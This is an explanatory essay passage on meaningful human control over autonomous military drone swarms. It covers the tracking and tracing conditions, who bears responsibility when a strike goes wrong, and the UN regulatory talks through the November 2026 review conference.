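If operators don't need to predict every movement, they need some other standard for how much control is enough. One candidate is meaningful human control, to which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more precise form in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
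- **Tracing.** It is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

These conditions don't require a person to approve every action, but pressing a button with no idea what will follow doesn't meet them.

Suppose an army captain sends twenty armed drones into an area of four square kilometres to destroy enemy tanks within the next hour. The drones decide among themselves where to search and which of them will attack each tank. The captain wants to destroy the tanks but spare civilians and any soldiers who surrender.

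The drones satisfy the tracking condition only if they would act differently when a fact that matters to the captain changed. How they divide up the ground doesn't affect her reasons, so she loses no control if that division is emergent. But if a school bus stopped beside a tank, she would want them to hold back, and drones that can recognise only tanks would attack anyway. Their attack would respect both the area and the goal, but she would not have meaningful control over it.

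Coordination can make this worse. Suppose one drone misses a tank and a second takes over the target, relying on the first one's report. The second drone may not notice that the bus has arrived since. The captain could reduce the risk by choosing an area without civilians, requiring each drone to look again before it attacks, or approving each attack herself. Approving each attack would give her more direct control, but if she had to approve them all within a few seconds, she might barely look at the pictures.

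The tracing condition requires someone to understand both the drones and the likely effects of using them. The programmer may know exactly how the drones divide up targets but have never heard of this valley, while the captain may know the valley but have heard only that the drones passed their tests. If a strike goes wrong because of how the software works in that kind of terrain, it might be that neither of them could have foreseen it. Training can close this gap without teaching the captain the algorithm, just as a driver can know that her car takes longer to stop on ice without knowing how its brakes work.

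It also matters whose reasons the drones respond to. Verbruggen compares two American air-defence systems. Commanders of the ship-based Aegis system write a new set of operating rules for each mission, while operators of the Patriot missile system choose from preset modes. Some argue that Aegis therefore reflects the commander's intent, while Patriot reflects the intent of its designers and testers. Verbruggen has a similar concern about swarm "playbooks", from which an operator selects a ready-made tactic. The operator may be relying on a designer's judgement in a situation the designer did not foresee.

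The two conditions do not specify how many facts a swarm must respond to, and human soldiers also overlook things. The conditions are more useful for finding specific weaknesses before a mission than for certifying a system in general. According to Verbruggen, scholars also disagree about what "meaningful human control" is. Some use the term for a person's place in the decision process, while others mean a legal mechanism or a design principle. The United States and Russia both opposed making it the focus of international talks.

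### Who is responsible

Verbruggen thinks that people should be fully accountable for what a swarm does, but questions whether it is fair to put that burden on an operator who is struggling to control it. Decentralised swarms worry her most, especially those with emergent coordination. She argues that lawmakers should not treat a swarm like a bullet or a shell. Much more can happen after a swarm is launched, so she thinks some control is necessary at that stage. An aircraft's crew can check just before attacking whether the situation has changed, but a swarm's simple sensors and slow links may not give its operator enough information to do so.

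In 2019 she wrote that operational military swarms were still a few decades away, but Hälterlein reports that Israeli forces used a drone swarm in combat in May 2021 to search for targets and relay information. However, the description he quotes of the swarm's collective abilities comes from its manufacturer.

Hälterlein objects to asking whether the human or the machine is in control. He argues that control now arises from the exchange of information between operators, software and drones, and that the dangers multiply if people look only at the operator's abilities or only at the weapon's autonomy. He thinks ideas such as individual responsibility fit such shared control badly, though he does not want to abandon legal standards.

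His view may help an investigator but is less helpful to a court, which can only convict particular people or organisations. Unless someone has settled in advance who is responsible for each part of the system, the captain can blame the software, the programmer can blame the captain, and both can blame the army that bought the drones. Hälterlein asks how to govern such systems but does not offer a way to assign responsibility.

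Others think ordinary command responsibility is enough. According to Hälterlein, some supporters of autonomous weapons, including government representatives, argue that people can use these weapons responsibly without supervising them, as long as a person has defined the permitted types of target beforehand. Russia took a similar position in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. It considered human control important but wanted each state to choose its own methods, and it saw no convincing case for new restrictions because existing law already applies.

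This position has a good answer to the argument from emergence: launching a swarm is itself a decision, and a captain can be held responsible for it even if she can't predict what each drone will do. If she launches a swarm over a town without any idea of its likely effects, the swarm's unpredictability makes her conduct worse.

But command responsibility in the strict legal sense covers commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes that they knew, or should have known, their subordinates were committing. Drones can't commit crimes, so a prosecutor would have to show that the captain herself was at fault. If the tests found no problems and she followed her training, she may not have been at fault, and it may be impossible to convict anyone. Her state could still owe compensation, because states are responsible for what their armed forces do. But holding someone responsible afterwards doesn't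 make the drones hold back when a bus arrives, so at best it satisfies the tracing condition but not the tracking condition.

### The law and the 2026 review conference

Existing humanitarian law applies to swarms, as it does to all weapons. Armed forces must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that these rules are hard to apply to autonomous weapons because the person who activates one may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

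Since the 2010s, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons including mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts drew up possible rules. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. This standard concerns effects, so a swarm with unpredictable flight paths could meet it if its attacks stayed within known limits.

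The draft also asks states to restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly, for instance by learning during the operation, without human involvement. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism that disables or destroys it.

The effect of these limits on a swarm depends on whether they apply to each drone or to the whole group. The draft defines an autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of "one or more weapons" and other components, which could cover a whole swarm. If a limit of five attacks applied to each drone instead, a swarm of twenty could carry out a hundred attacks.

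The experts agreed on a later version on 4 September 2026, according to Italy's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had demanded last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. In a working paper for the experts' final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) went further and called for a binding instrument that would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.

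The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Before the meeting, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations. But the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

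Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the current framework that no single country could block. Until states adopt new rules, swarms remain subject to existing humanitarian law, and governments will continue to disagree about how much human control that law requires.
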